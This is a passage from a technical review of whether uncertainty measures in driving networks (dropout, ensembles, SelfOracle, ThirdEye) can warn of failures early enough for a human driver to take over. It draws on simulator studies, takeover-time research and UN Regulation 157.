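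The 90% is only a rough guide because successive seconds are not independent. High scores tend to come in runs, which makes a chance crossing in any seven seconds less likely than 90%, but each second contains six frames, any of which can cross the threshold, and that makes one more likely. A direct check would be to count how often the score crosses the threshold during seven-second stretches that end without a crash. The crossings in the table would be evidence that uncertainty rises before a crash if that rate were, say, 40%, but not if it were 90%.

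The three-second comparison avoids this problem because it uses one reading before a crash and one before an ordinary moment. It is the better evidence that mutual information has some connection with crashes. The table adds little evidence about how early a useful warning would come.

### Watching the image or the network's attention

Later studies in the same simulator included many more failures. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, which introduced SelfOracle, used 72 drives of two laps each, at up to 30 mph. Three steering networks drove on three tracks, first in the sunshine they had trained in and then in darkness, rain, snow and fog. The drives produced 765 crashes and departures from the road.

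SelfOracle's score depends only on the camera image, not on how the steering network processes it. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught 76% to 81% of failures, depending on the steering network.

Another version of the monitor shows that a high area under the ROC curve does not guarantee a good alarm. This version predicted each image from the ones before it and had an area of 0.92, the same as the standard autoencoder. But it caught only 10% of failures at the threshold calculated from normal driving, because nearly all its scores before failures were below that threshold.

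The team also varied how early the alarm had to come. They expected early prediction to be much harder, but predictions six seconds before a failure were only slightly worse than those just before it. They advise caution about this result because the simulated rain, snow and fog grew heavier and lighter over a 60-second cycle, so the weather six seconds before a crash was nearly the same as at the crash. A monitor that responds to heavy snow would give a high score at both times, so it would appear to predict the crash early without any information about when it was coming.

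Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, tried to get closer to the steering network itself. Their monitor is based on attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the image affects the steering. It works as follows:

1. For each pixel, calculate how much the steering command would change if the pixel changed slightly. This is the derivative of the command with respect to the pixel.
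2. Repeat this for 20 copies of the image with random noise added, and average the 20 maps, because a single map fluctuates a great deal.
3. Turn the map into one number. One of the two best methods compares each map with the previous one and averages the change over all pixels.
4. Raise the alarm if the highest number in a short window is above a threshold set from normal driving.

The method assumes that in normal driving the important pixels lie along the edges of the lane, while before a failure some of them are scattered over the background and the attention map changes more from frame to frame. The printed formula can miss this change because it adds up increases and decreases with their signs. If attention moved from the road to the sky without changing in total, the score would be zero. The software may use absolute values instead, since the distribution fitted to the scores covers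 only positive numbers.

### Comparing the monitors on 265 failures

Grewal and colleagues compared dropout and ensembles with both of these monitors. They used 71 laps from the earlier studies: 21 in extreme weather and darkness, 30 in milder rain, fog and snow, and 20 in sunshine with faulty steering networks. A tool created the faults by imitating training mistakes, such as wrong labels or a badly chosen learning rate. The car left the track 265 times. The team counted a failure as caught if the alarm sounded within a one-second window set one, two or three seconds before the failure.

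Each threshold comes from the Gamma fit to normal sunny laps, and the results for each monitor use the quantile that gave it the best F3 score. Each pair in the table gives precision first, then recall.

| Monitor | Quantile | 1 s before | 2 s before | 3 s before | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 0.99 | 39% / 98% | 38% / 95% | 34% / 83% | 37% / 92% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.999 | 81% / 100% | 81% / 97% | 71% / 84% | 78% / 94% |
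| Ensemble of 50 | 0.999 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 84% | 96% / 94% |
| SelfOracle | 0.99 | 67% / 94% | 60% / 79% | 53% / 64% | 60% / 79% |
| ThirdEye | 0.95 | 25% / 93% | 25% / 89% | 24% / 82% | 24% / 88% |

Dropout and the ensemble of five caught nearly the same share of failures, but about 63% of dropout's alarms were false, compared with 22% of the ensemble's. More passes did not help, as dropout with 128 passes still had an average precision of 36% and a recall of 88%. Raising the dropout rate did not help either. The lowest rate tested, 5%, gave the best results, and networks with rates above 40% could not finish a lap. These results fit the theoretical objection that dropout varies a network only around one trained solution.

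Some of the difference in precision comes from the thresholds. The ensemble's quantile allows one false alarm in 1,000 normal windows, while dropout's allows ten and ThirdEye's allows 50. But applying the stricter quantile to dropout lowered its F3 score, because its uncertainty scores before failures were not far enough above those in normal driving.

All the monitors were worse at predicting failures three seconds ahead than one second ahead. The five-network ensemble's F3 score fell from 96% at one second to 80% at three, and dropout's fell from 81% to 69%. An ensemble of 50 networks caught 84% of failures at three seconds, the same share as the ensemble of five.

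### Which drives the false alarms came from

The precision figures depend on where Grewal and colleagues looked for false alarms, which they describe in two ways. When describing their method, they say they took false positives from the normal sunny laps. In the results, they say they measured precision in "anomalous conditions", which they use to explain why it is lower than the threshold would suggest. The *ThirdEye* paper contains the same two statements.

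Measured precision depends heavily on where false positives are counted. A monitor that only detected snow, and sounded its alarm continuously while it snowed, would catch every failure in the snowy laps. Its precision would be 100% if false positives came from the sunny laps, but nearly all its alarms would be false if false positives came from the safe stretches of the snowy laps.

The numbers fit somewhat better if false alarms were counted on the sunny laps. In milder weather, the ensemble of five caught 100% of failures at one second with a precision of 100%. If false alarms in that weather counted, the ensemble never raised an alarm in the safe parts of 30 laps of rain, fog and snow, some of them heavy. Another hint comes from SelfOracle, whose developers did count false alarms in bad weather. At the 0.99 quantile, they measured a precision of 37% with the type of network that Grewal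 and colleagues used. In the later comparison, SelfOracle's precision in extreme weather was 72% at the same quantile. But the two studies defined their windows differently, so neither hint is conclusive.

If the false alarms did come from sunny laps, a precision of 78% means only that the ensemble can tell the moments before a failure from driving in good conditions with a sound network. A driver who has set off in snow needs it to pick out the dangerous moments of that drive, and the 78% does not establish that it can.

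### High uncertainty or rising uncertainty

The fall in recall over the three seconds avoids this problem, because recall doesn't depend on false alarms. A monitor that detected only the weather would catch about as many failures at three seconds as at one, because snow doesn't start or stop that quickly. If recall is much lower at three seconds than at one, the score must have been rising in the last few seconds. The next table gives the recall of two of the monitors for each kind of failure.

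| | 1 s before | 2 s before | 3 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ensemble of 5** | | | |
| Extreme weather | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Milder weather | 100% | 97% | 70% |
| Faulty networks | 100% | 96% | 81% |
| **SelfOracle** | | | |
| Extreme weather | 100% | 96% | 89% |
| Milder weather | 98% | 91% | 62% |
| Faulty networks | 82% | 49% | 41% |

In extreme weather, the ensemble's recall did not change with the time before the failure. Grewal and colleagues treat this as a strength, but we would also expect it if uncertainty was high throughout the drive. In milder weather and with faulty networks, recall was lower further ahead of the failure, so uncertainty did rise before some failures as the car approached the edge of the track. Before 30% of the failures in milder weather, the score was still below the threshold three seconds ahead and crossed it only in about the last two seconds.

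One likely reason for a late rise is that the car has already gone off course. A car close to the edge of the track has an unusual view of the road, which raises the uncertainty of networks trained on driving near the middle. The faulty-network laps support this explanation. Their images show the same sunny tracks as the training data, and SelfOracle doesn't use the steering network, so the fault could affect its score only by putting the car in an odd position. SelfOracle's recall on these laps doubled from 41% at three seconds before the crash to 82% at one second.

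Something similar may be true of the ensembles. The laps had already been recorded, and Grewal and colleagues had to train new networks for dropout and for the ensembles, so these networks apparently scored images from drives that another network had steered. If so, an ensemble of sound networks could respond only to where the fault had taken the car, not to the fault itself. It still caught 81% of these failures three seconds ahead, which suggests that the faulty networks were often driving oddly well before the car left the track.

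A warning that the car is off course can still be useful, but a camera and a lane detector could give it without measuring uncertainty. The proposed takeover trigger is meant to give a more valuable warning, that the policy is about to make a mistake.

### Two rankings of the same monitors

Two studies that used the same sets of laps ranked the older monitors, ThirdEye and SelfOracle, in opposite order. Stocco and colleagues, who developed ThirdEye, reported an average F3 score of 85% for it and 57% for SelfOracle. Grewal and colleagues later reported 66% for ThirdEye and 75% for SelfOracle.

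Part of the change comes from the windows, which Stocco and colleagues defined by a fixed number of frames. The laps came from computers with different frame rates, so the windows covered different lengths of time. Grewal and colleagues corrected this. They also included the 0.99 quantile for SelfOracle, while the earlier study tested both monitors only at 0.95.

The earlier table may also contain an error. It gives SelfOracle an F3 score of 33% in extreme weather, but the average precision of 23% and average recall of 87% it lists correspond to an F3 score of 68%. Averaging over separate laps can produce a mismatch, but most of the other entries for the same kind of window agree closely with the F3 formula. If the score were 68%, SelfOracle's overall average would be 69%, and ThirdEye's lead in its own study would shrink from 28 points to 16.

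The two comparisons do agree that SelfOracle, which checks only the image, does better when the image is unusual, and that ThirdEye, which checks how the network uses the image, does better when the network is at fault. In the later comparison, SelfOracle was well ahead in extreme weather (92% to 66%), and ThirdEye was well ahead with faulty networks (84% to 57%). The ensemble of five beat ThirdEye in all three sets of laps. It was slightly behind SelfOracle in extreme weather, at 87%, but well ahead of it in the other two sets.

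### Computing time

An alarm has to process images as fast as the camera produces them. Grewal and colleagues measured how long each monitor took to process an image on a desktop processor, using all 16 virtual cores.

| Monitor | Time per image |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 2.5 ms |
| SelfOracle | 12.8 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 128 passes | 46.9 ms |

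At ten frames a second, a monitor has 100 milliseconds per image, so all of these are fast enough. ThirdEye took 105 times as long as the ensembles. If that figure is relative to the ensemble of five, ThirdEye needed about a quarter of a second per image, which is too slow.

An ensemble is faster than dropout, even though dropout needs only one network. Dropout with 32 passes runs that network 32 times, while an ensemble of five needs only five runs, which the processor can do in parallel. An ensemble requires more training and memory, but memory hardly mattered here because each network took up only 4.7 megabytes, and even 50 of them needed 1.37 gigabytes while running.

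Current driving models are much larger. A model with 10 billion parameters, such as the one Yu and colleagues used to check written explanations against paths, takes about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so an ensemble of five would take 100. Dropout would avoid the extra memory but would still need many passes through a network that may barely be fast enough for one. The good results for ensembles come from networks small enough that running several takes little extra memory or computation.

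### What an empty track leaves out

All the steering networks in these tests only had to keep a car on an empty road. The SelfOracle study used three network designs, but the other studies used only PilotNet or its first version, DAVE-2. In traffic, networks can also disagree when waiting and overtaking are both reasonable, so an ensemble's false alarm rate could be much higher.

Most of the failures were also of one kind, in which the car drifted or drove off the track. Another car's behaviour can cause a collision on a road that looks familiar. The networks in the weather tests had trained on the same tracks they later drove in rain and snow, so those results do not cover unfamiliar roads either. The test by Filos and colleagues covered unfamiliar roads, and ensemble variance was informative four seconds before 50 simulated crashes, but that test had no comparable false alarm rate.

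The car's speed also limits the results. A car covers 40 metres in three seconds at 30 mph (48 km/h), but in 1.4 seconds at 100 km/h. If uncertainty rises when something unusual comes into view at a given distance, the lead time shrinks as speed increases. Michelmore and colleagues planned to test higher speeds for this reason.

Stocco and colleagues justify three seconds as the furthest window with studies of automatic seat belts, which need between half a second and three seconds to tighten before a crash, and with an earlier study in the same simulator, in which three seconds was judged enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph. These reasons have little to do with drivers, who must look up and work out what is happening before they take over.

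Nobody took control in any of these tests. The car kept driving after each alarm until it failed or finished the lap, so a "caught" failure means only that the alarm sounded before the failure.

### Uncertainty and errors in traffic

Evidence from traffic is less direct. Of the 100 moments when Wintel and colleagues' diffusion planner was most uncertain, only 16 involved a collision or unsafe driving, but the variance used to measure uncertainty came from a single network.

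Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, instead tried to predict how well a policy would drive without letting it drive. Engineers often test a policy by comparing its output with what an expert driver did in recorded drives. This is cheap and safe, but a low average error doesn't guarantee good driving in a closed-loop test, where the policy's own actions determine what it sees next. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so the average can be low even if the policy fails in the few moments that matter.

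Their remedy is to give each error a weight that depends on the policy's uncertainty at that moment:

weighted error = average over all frames of (uncertainty^γ × error)

The uncertainty is the variance over several dropout passes, and γ sets how strongly it counts. The full measure is a weighted sum of several such averages, each for a different kind of error.

In an invented example, two policies are tested on 100 recorded frames. Of these, 95 are easy, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and five are hard, with an uncertainty of 1. Policy A has an error of 0.1 in every frame. Policy B has an error of 0.05 in the easy frames and 1.05 in the hard ones. Both have an unweighted average error of 0.1. With γ = 1, the weighted error is 0.0145 for A and 0.057 for B, about four times as high. If crashes happen in hard moments, B is more dangerous, and only the weighted error reflects this difference.

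Aich and colleagues tested this with 82 versions of TransFuser, a planner that combines camera images with laser measurements of distance. The versions differed in their image-processing networks, inputs and training length. Each drove the Longest6 routes in CARLA. The team then calculated how closely each measure on recorded data correlated with the driving score.

| Measure on recorded data | Correlation with driving score |
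|---|---|
| Share of frames with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.22 |
| Share of frames with a large error relative to the expert's steering | 0.56 |
| Errors weighted by dropout uncertainty | 0.69 |
| Errors weighted by ensemble uncertainty | 0.80 |

The best earlier measure reached a correlation of about 0.61. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation accounted for, is about half for dropout weights and nearly two thirds for ensemble weights. Ensembles also did better than dropout on the empty track.

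The figures may be somewhat too high. The team optimised the weights in the sum and doesn't describe using a separate set of policies to do so. Some of the 82 versions also drove with dropout switched on, at rates of 10% to 30%, to widen the range of driving quality. A wider range tends to raise the correlation of any sensible measure, though it should also do so for the competing measures.

The weighted error's advantage was less consistent in tests with small robot vehicles. On short indoor courses with traffic lights and moving toys, it did best. On longer outdoor routes along a pedestrian walkway, it correlated most closely with completing the route, but the plain average error correlated more closely with the driving score.

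These results support one premise of the takeover proposal, that errors in uncertain moments do more harm than errors elsewhere. They don't show that uncertainty rises before a particular crash, because each policy contributes only one number for all its driving. The measure also needs the expert's action, which is not available on the road. It gives almost no weight to errors a policy makes with low uncertainty, which a takeover alarm would miss.

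The team also took the uncertainty weights from one network and used them for all 82 policies, instead of calculating each policy's own. The correlation was 0.67 with weights from a briefly trained network and 0.73 with weights from a fully trained one, close to the original 0.69. So the weights seem to mark scenes that are difficult for any policy of this type, such as a busy junction, more than gaps in one policy's training. That is an advantage for rating policies but a drawback for an alarm, because the uncertainty may be high at every busy junction, including those the policy handles well.

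### Forecasting collisions from positions

Collisions in traffic can also be forecast without any measure of uncertainty, from where the vehicles are and how they are moving. Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, describe a tool called Foresee that does this to find faults in driving systems. It starts from a simulated drive in CARLA that ended without a crash and looks for near misses:

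1. It finds the vehicles and pedestrians that came close to the car.
2. It checks which of them crossed the car's path. For those that did not, it varies the car's speed and turning rate slightly and checks whether their paths would then have come dangerously close.
3. It ranks these moments by risk and cuts out a short piece of the drive around each of the riskiest.
4. It runs each piece again with a small change, such as a faster model of car or a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle, and records whether a collision follows.

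Naziri and colleagues tested end-to-end and modular driving systems in more than 34,000 simulations. Foresee exposed 129% more failures than random selection of moments did, and 38% more than selection by SelfOracle's score. The second comparison suggests that, in traffic, an unusual image is a weaker sign of danger than two paths about to cross. For example, a van that pulls out on a sunny day may look like hundreds of vans in the training data, in which case SelfOracle's score would stay low.

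Foresee is a testing tool rather than an alarm. It analyzes a finished drive using the exact position and speed of every road user from the simulator, which a car would have to estimate from its sensors. Its forecasts also don't depend on whether the policy has detected the van, so an alarm based on them could sound when the policy is already braking. Of the monitors used on the empty track, the comparison includes only SelfOracle, which measures how unusual the image is. The result therefore doesn't show how well disagreement within an ensemble would have found the same near misses.

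## Whether a driver can take over in time

In the simulator tests, the best alarms sounded about three seconds before most failures. Whether that is early enough depends on the driver. A driver who is already watching the road may react in a second and a half, while one holding a phone usually needs longer. Both then need more time to bring the car under control.

### The steps of a takeover

After an alarm, the driver has to notice it, look at the road, understand the scene, choose a response, put hands and feet on the controls, act, and then stabilise the car. Some of these steps overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, stresses that looking, understanding, intending to act and being able to control the car develop at different rates. In Feng's example, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver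 to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and answers "I'm ready", which may reflect a grasp of the scene or just a wish to comply.

Researchers most often measure takeover time, though they sometimes time the first glance or the first touch of the wheel. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, define takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. In practice this usually means turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Takeover time does not include stabilising the car afterwards.

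Comparisons within experiments give a rough idea of how long each step takes. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. The table lists some of its comparisons, along with the step that each factor compared probably affects most.

| Step | Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
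|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |
| Looking at the road | Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Looking at the road | Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s |
| Moving hands to the wheel | Holding a device instead of not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Understanding the scene | Traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |
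| Several steps | Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |

The figures for sound, closed eyes and traffic each rest on five or fewer experiments, and they can't be added together because the steps overlap. Drivers who watched a fixed screen were hardly slower than drivers with nothing to do, but those holding a device were more than a second slower. In related work that Zhang and colleagues describe, drivers took longer to move their arms from the other task to the controls than to perceive and process the request.

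### Attentive and distracted drivers

The experiments produced 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The range is wide partly because drivers take longer when they have more time available. People who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign needed 0.87 seconds on average. People who saw a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds, which is a poor measure of how fast they could have reacted.

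Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates these influences. It adds up adjustments on a logarithmic scale:

average takeover time = e^(1.062 + adjustments)

For an attentive Level 2 supervisor who hears an alarm in an urgent situation, the adjustments are −0.213 for the sound and −0.466 for the urgency. The sum is 0.383, which gives 1.5 seconds. A Level 3 driver looking at a handheld device gets three further adjustments: 0.285 for the higher level of automation, 0.098 for the visual task and 0.231 for the device. The sum is 0.997, which gives 2.7 seconds. Having to take other road users into account adds 0.182 for either driver and raises the times to 1.8 and 3.3 seconds.

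These are averages, and a car must also be safe with slower drivers. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side. Liang and colleagues list one experiment in which young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds, about half the average. If distracted drivers' times average 2.7 seconds with the same proportional spread and follow a log-normal distribution, one driver in 20 needs more than about 5.3 seconds.

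The true tail of takeover times may be worse than reported, because some participants never react and so have no takeover time to include in the averages. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where drivers may sense less danger than on a road and so have less reason to hurry.

Takeover times from real cars can be much shorter. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds. The drivers were probably test drivers employed to watch the road. If so, they were unusually attentive, and their times are a poor guide to how fast a customer would react.

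Drivers can be slow to take control when they are under no time pressure. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton, examines these unhurried takeovers. According to Eureka's account of the experiment, *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove in a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task, and needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

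The slowest drivers in this experiment may have been able to react faster, but no emergency required them to. Drivers may likewise see no reason to hurry when an uncertainty alarm sounds on a road that looks ordinary. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) suggests that designers should focus on the range of takeover times as well as the average.

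### From the first movement to regained control

A car may still be getting closer to the vehicle ahead after its driver has responded by touching the brake. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, measured this on real roads with Level 2 systems. Their dataset has 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, each with video and vehicle signals from ten seconds before the system disengaged to ten seconds after. They analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver kept following the lane or the car ahead, excluding turns, lane changes and stops at red lights.

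Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the gap was still closing when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Among takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

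Part of this fall is simple arithmetic. If the gap is s, the closing speed is c and the driver brakes so that the closing speed drops by b each second, then

change in time to collision per second = −1 + (s × b) / c²

After a takeover, the time to collision can fall even if the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, for example, the time to collision is three seconds. Braking that reduces the closing speed by 2 m/s every second avoids a crash, because it brings the closing speed to zero within 25 metres. But the time to collision initially falls by 0.4 seconds per second. It rises immediately only if the braking exceeds 3.3 m/s², which is the square of the closing speed divided by the gap.

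Wang and Zhou also estimated how long conflicts took to resolve. They counted a conflict as resolved when, for at least a second, the gap stopped closing or the time to collision returned to its level before the takeover. The median was 2.1 seconds after disengagement, and about a quarter of conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

These drivers were supposed to be supervising, and they chose when to step in. Of those who braked or steered, 65.6% started before the system disengaged. A driver who has just looked up from a film would probably need longer to resolve the same conflict.

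Part of the reason is that a driver's view of the situation is still poor in the first seconds. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models three limits: errors in judging distance, a strong reaction to rapidly approaching objects, and a delay between deciding and acting. The model re-estimates these limits from the driver's first steering and pedal movements. In a study with 41 drivers, it predicted more of the hazardous takeovers, and predicted them earlier, than versions that did not adapt.

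Sun and colleagues note that the usual checks on a driver, eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, are only weakly related to a safe takeover. A car that returned control as soon as it detected both could hand over to a driver who hadn't yet noticed an obstacle.

### What three seconds allow at 30 and 70 mph

Suppose an alarm sounds three seconds before the car would hit a stationary obstacle, and the driver can only brake. The distance needed is

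speed × response time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

The next table uses the model's averages of 1.5 seconds for an attentive driver and 2.7 seconds for a distracted one. It assumes the driver brakes hard, at 6 m/s², as soon as the response begins.

| Speed and driver | Distance available | Response distance | Braking distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph, attentive | 40 m | 20 m | 15 m | Stops 5 m short of the obstacle |
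| 30 mph, distracted | 40 m | 36 m | 15 m | Hits it at about 26 mph |
| 70 mph, attentive | 94 m | 47 m | 82 m | Hits it at about 46 mph |
| 70 mph, distracted | 94 m | 84 m | 82 m | Hits it at about 66 mph |

Only the attentive driver at 30 mph avoids the crash. The distracted driver has 0.3 seconds left to brake at either speed, so taking over achieves little. At 70 mph, even the attentive driver would need 4.1 seconds of warning to stop in time, and the distracted driver would need 5.3 seconds. A distracted driver at the slow end of the range, who takes 5.3 seconds to respond, would need 7.9 seconds of warning.

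The assumption about braking is generous. Among the real takeovers that Wang and Zhou labelled as rapid closing, the median peak deceleration was 3.3 m/s². At that rate, even the attentive driver starting at 30 mph would still be going about 15 mph when they hit the obstacle. However, the drivers in those takeovers may not have needed to brake harder, because the vehicle ahead was often still moving.

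Correcting a departure from the track, the usual failure in the simulator tests, takes much less room. With three seconds of warning, an attentive driver would have about 1.5 seconds to correct the steering, but the distracted driver would still have only 0.3 seconds.

The table also combines alarms and drivers from separate experiments. No person heard the simulator alarms, and in the usual takeover experiments the researchers controlled when the request came. HG-DAgger came closer to combining the two, but its human driver judged when to take over without an alarm, so it does not show how quickly people respond to a policy's own uncertainty.

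An alarm triggered by the policy's uncertainty could be harder to act on than a typical takeover request. When two crashed cars block the lane, as in several of the simulator experiments, the driver can see the reason for the request at once. High uncertainty might come from a tar seam, a strange shadow or nothing important, and the driver would have to search the scene for a cause. A signal that shows where the hazard is might help, although Zhang and colleagues found no reduction in average takeover time from such signals.

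### How much warning drivers need

The time budget is the time between a takeover request and the point where the system can no longer cope. Seven seconds is common for distracted drivers, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that it may be too short. In an early experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers who had seven seconds still showed a poor grasp of the situation.

Drivers react faster when they have less time to take over, but they still have less time left afterward. Wu and colleagues gave drivers between 3 and 15 seconds to take over at 60 km/h. With three seconds, the average takeover time was 2.07 seconds, which left about 0.9 seconds. To stop for a stationary obstacle from that speed, a car braking at 6 m/s² would have to start 1.4 seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle. With seven seconds, drivers took 2.98 seconds and had about four left. Hurried drivers are also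 more likely to brake or steer too sharply.

Liang and colleagues propose setting the budget separately for each situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer covers the manoeuvre and any error in the prediction. Across ten experiments, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Li and colleagues compared buffers of three to six seconds and found that four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the chosen limit. With a four-second buffer, the distracted driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.7 seconds would need at least 6.7 seconds of warning, more than twice the lead time at which the simulator alarms were tested.

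A takeover request can come too early, because a driver who sees no problem for a long time afterward may take it for a false alarm. Wan and Wu tested lead times of up to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable. The appropriate lead time also depends on speed. According to Tanshi and Söffker, seven seconds is too long at 80 km/h but suits speeds of 100 to 130 km/h. Preferences also vary between people, and older participants in another experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15.

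A system can schedule a takeover request for the end of a motorway well in advance, but the time budget of an uncertainty alarm depends on when an unexpected scene raises the policy's uncertainty. If the score doesn't begin to rise until two seconds before the failure, no useful threshold will give the driver seven seconds.

The rules for Level 3 cars do not rely on the driver reacting quickly. UN Regulation 157, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h and uses the term "transition demand" for a takeover request. If the driver does not resume control during the transition phase, the system must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre that minimises danger to occupants and other road users.

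The system must also deal with sudden hazards itself. It has to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from its maximum speed, and to avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in when

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

This has the same form as the budget for a human driver. The fraction is the warning time needed for braking at 6 m/s², and the remaining 0.35 seconds is in effect the system's response time. At a closing speed of 70 mph, the total would be 2.96 seconds, so a three-second alarm would be just early enough for an automatic system that begins braking almost at once, but too late for any of the drivers in the table.

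Regulation 157 assumes that the system can still drive while the person gets ready to take over. That assumption may not hold after an uncertainty alarm, which sounds when the policy may no longer be reliable. Unless the car has a fallback that works independently of the policy, the policy must keep driving through the scene that triggered the alarm.

A separate UN rule, Regulation 171, covers Level 2 driver assistance. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulation for cars that drive entirely by themselves. According to a UN notice (2026), the draft has the provisional number 185, and countries have six months to object.

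### False alarms and long, uneventful drives

Participants in takeover experiments know that something will probably happen. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, the same people took part in several conditions. The second takeover was a second faster than the first, and being able to anticipate the request shortened the takeover by about half a second. The best version of PilotNet went about five hours on the motorway between failures, so its driver would be closer to an unprepared participant than to a practised one.

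Supervising for a long time also makes drivers less alert. Liang and colleagues distinguish fatigue, which boredom or prolonged monitoring can cause, from drowsiness, the tendency to fall asleep. Both reduce the mental capacity drivers need to understand what is happening. A driver who was attentive at the start of a journey may not be two hours later, even while still watching the road. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness or the length of the automated drive in their analysis because many experiments did not report them, so the 1.5-second figure does not account for either.

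False alarms could make drivers respond faster or slower. In the earlier PilotNet example, 360 alarms in 100 hours were false and 19 were correct. Each needless takeover gives the driver practice at moving their hands to the wheel, which might make the next takeover faster. But the driver also learns that most alarms are false, and may look up more slowly at the next one.

False alarms could cancel much of a good alarm's benefit by leading the driver to ignore it. Suppose an alarm sounds before 94% of failures, the driver responds to 90% of alarms, and 80% of those responses come in time. The driver then prevents 0.94 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 68%, of failures. An alarm that sounded before every failure would raise this only to 72%. If that improvement required a lower alarm threshold, and the extra false alarms led the driver to ignore 30% of alarms, the share would fall to 56%.

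Measuring this effect would take a long experiment with few real failures, because the driver has to learn from experience how often the alarm is right. A half-hour simulator session with six takeovers is too short, and its takeovers are too frequent.

### Failures without an alarm

An uncertainty alarm stays silent when the policy fails with low uncertainty, so the driver must notice the problem without help. In the simulator comparison, the alarm missed about one in six failures at three seconds' notice, even with 50 networks. Researchers call these silent failures, and they have led to real crashes, including those of a Tesla in Florida in 2016 and an Uber test car in Tempe in 2018.

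Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied silent failures, in which the system neither reacts properly to a hazard nor gives a warning. In a moving-base simulator, 48 drivers supervised a Level 2 system on a city route, half of them by day and half by night. Each driver faced six failures, with hazards such as a parked car pulling out or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds each time.

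In 32 of the 218 events analysed, about 15%, the driver did not take over. Darkness and hidden hazards made this much more likely. When drivers did take over, they did so late, on average about 1.1 seconds before the collision. To avoid hitting a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h, a driver who brakes at 6 m/s² must start braking about 1.2 seconds before the car would otherwise hit it.

The experiment counted a takeover as successful once a driver turned the wheel by 10 degrees or pressed the brake by 10%. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event, so the experiment did not test whether the driver would have avoided the crash. The 85% success rate is therefore the share of drivers who responded, and the share who would have avoided the crash could be considerably lower. All the drivers had also practised on a silent failure beforehand, and most were in their twenties.

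Wang and colleagues tested whether windscreen displays could help drivers. One display drew boxes around the objects the system had detected, so drivers could see when it had missed a pedestrian. Another showed the car's planned path for the next few seconds. Some drivers saw both displays and some saw neither.

The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own understanding of the situation by 0.6 points, from an average of 5.2 with no display. Drivers who rated their understanding higher were more likely to take over and did so earlier. But the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, though with only 12 drivers per display, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

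Showing the planned path mainly affected trust. It raised the trust rating by about 16 points over no display, and showing both boxes and the path raised it by about 21; the average rating was 46. The combination did not significantly improve understanding. This is worrying because the system was failing in these events. A display that makes drivers more comfortable without helping them notice a missing pedestrian could delay their response to a silent failure.

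A continuous display of uncertainty might avoid this by showing drivers when to trust the system less. An attentive driver could see the reading rise and put both hands on the wheel before it reached the alarm threshold. The display would help less if the driver was absorbed in a film and had to look up to see it. The slow responses to purely visual requests suggest that many would not look. The reading would also stay low if the system failed while its uncertainty was low, giving the driver no reason to doubt the car when one was most needed. Wang and colleagues left numerical confidence scores off their boxes to avoid overloading the drivers, so their results do not show which of these effects would be larger.

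## Handing control to an automatic fallback

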